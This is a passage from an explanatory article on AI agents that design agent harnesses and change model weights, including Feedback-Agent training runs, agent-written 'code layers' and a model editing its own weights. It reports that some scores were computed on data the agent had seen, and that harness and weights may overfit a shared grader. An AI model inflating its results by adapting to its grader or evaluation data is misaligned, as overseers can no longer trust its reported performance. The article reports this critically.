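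Nearly all the designed agents have worked only on benchmark tasks, which come with clear instructions and a grader. A loop with a shell isn't specific to any benchmark, and the harness from Xu's experiment also ran on five benchmarks that weren't used to design it. There is less evidence from ordinary work. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Harness Uses a Two-Layer Super-Agent to Coordinate Work* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek keeps an agent running to help develop the agent's own harness. The agent reproduces software problems, works on fixes and helps respond to code review. This evidence comes from a brief news report, not a measurement.

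The best designers of 2026 are agents, which can search run records far too long for a prompt. This is the best-supported objection to the view that a designer need not be an agent, but it shows only that agency helps a designer do good work, not that a designer needs it to produce an agent at all. A designer can also achieve some quality without agency, since the agents designed by Meta Agent Search still beat the hand-made ones on average when the designer saw none of its earlier designs.

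How much agency adds beyond that is uncertain, because the newer designers also run on much better models and receive more information. A clean test would run the same model as a single call, inside a fixed loop and as a coding agent, with an equal token budget for each.

### The limit set by frozen weights

None of these designers change the weights, so a designer may acquire better tools, but its model reasons no better after the last round than before the first. In July 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported on a widely read post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, which placed recursive self-improvement in the harness rather than in models that change their own weights. Several other projects from 2026 do change the weights.

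#### SIA

SIA uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a second role, as the Feedback-Agent, which reads the full log after each run and then either rewrites the harness or trains gpt-oss-120b. The Feedback-Agent also chooses the training method. The training uses LoRA, a common technique that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On all three tasks in the study, the Feedback-Agent revised the harness until the score stopped rising and then switched to training.

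| Task | First agent | Harness changes only | Harness and weight changes | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU program (1,500 / runtime in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Denoising gene activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The clearest gain is on the GPU program, which performs a step in predicting the structure of proteins. Training cut its runtime from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. Most attempts at such a program fail or run slowly, so the Feedback-Agent chose a method that gives each attempt *i* a weight of

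w_i ∝ exp(r_i / β)

where r_i is the attempt's reward and β controls how strongly the training favours the best attempts. With β = 0.5, an attempt with a reward of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with a reward of 0. The model therefore learns mainly from its rare successes.

The result on criminal charges is much less reliable. The training rewards came from running the model's scripts on the test cases, so the 70.1% does not measure accuracy on unseen cases. The 50.0% may have the same problem, because the Feedback-Agent read logs of runs on the evaluation data.

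Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives a model knowledge of a subject that no harness can supply. Their denoising result only weakly supports this. The improvement came with two lines of code that round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The harness search never proposed those lines, though it could have. The study also didn't test training alone, so it can't show how much the combination adds.

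People supplied the task descriptions, the graders, the model to be trained and the training software. Claude's own weights never changed, so the designer did not improve along with its product. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that the harness and the trained model's weights adapt to the same grader and to each other, so they may score well together but do badly once either changes.

#### doubleAI's experiment

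People normally choose a network's architecture before training, and the training run changes only the weights. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company's account of early experiments, describes putting an agent inside the training run. The agent examines the network's internal state, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the architecture.

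Its most unusual change is the "code layer", a small program that the agent writes and inserts into the network as a new layer. Ordinary training then determines how much the network relies on it. In one experiment, a network learned to run classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised its accuracy on those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. A program applies the same rule to an input of any size, so it can handle sizes missing from the training examples.

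In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model the agent worked on. It used a code layer that reads its internal state, and its accuracy on two 2026 math competitions rose from 64% to 71%, or roughly four more problems in total if each competition has about 30.

doubleAI expects models that train and redesign themselves, with "people setting only the goal and the rules". In these experiments, people also picked the networks and the weaknesses to work on. A code layer also has much in common with a harness, because it too is a readable program written by a language model. Part of the gain therefore comes from the same skill that harness design uses, applied inside the network.

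*Reactive Optimizers* (2026) gives an agent a narrower role in training. The agent keeps rewriting two programs while a network learns. One collects statistics the agent chooses, such as the size of each update relative to the weights it changes, and the other controls the updates.

#### Editing weights directly

An agent can also change a model without training it. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the best case, changing about 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on a set of math problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

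Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model do this to itself. Qwen3.5-27B received its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session in which all training functions were blocked. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal state. One of its tools weakens whatever a weight matrix *W* writes in a chosen direction *u*, a vector of length 1:

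W′ = W − α · u · uᵀ · W

For any input *h*, the part of the output that lies along *u* becomes

uᵀW′h = (1 − α) · uᵀWh

and the rest of the output stays the same. With α = 0.3, a contribution of 10 in that direction falls to 7. A model that finds a direction linked to some fault, such as repeating a sentence endlessly, can turn it down in this way.

The best of eight sessions raised accuracy on 490 new math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one case, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times without answering. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing this fault rather than from better mathematics. In five of the eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit after testing it.

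Among smaller models of the same family, the one with 2 billion parameters made no edits, and those with 4 and 9 billion made edits that left them unable to solve any test problems. People provided the practice problems, the tools and an initial diagnosis of how the model fails, and added a final check on problems that the model could not see.

In this case, an agent made a model that only answers questions. A single model call can also write an agent, so either the designer or its product can be an agent without the other being one. The experiment did not involve recursive improvement, because each session started from the original weights and an improved model never made the next edit.
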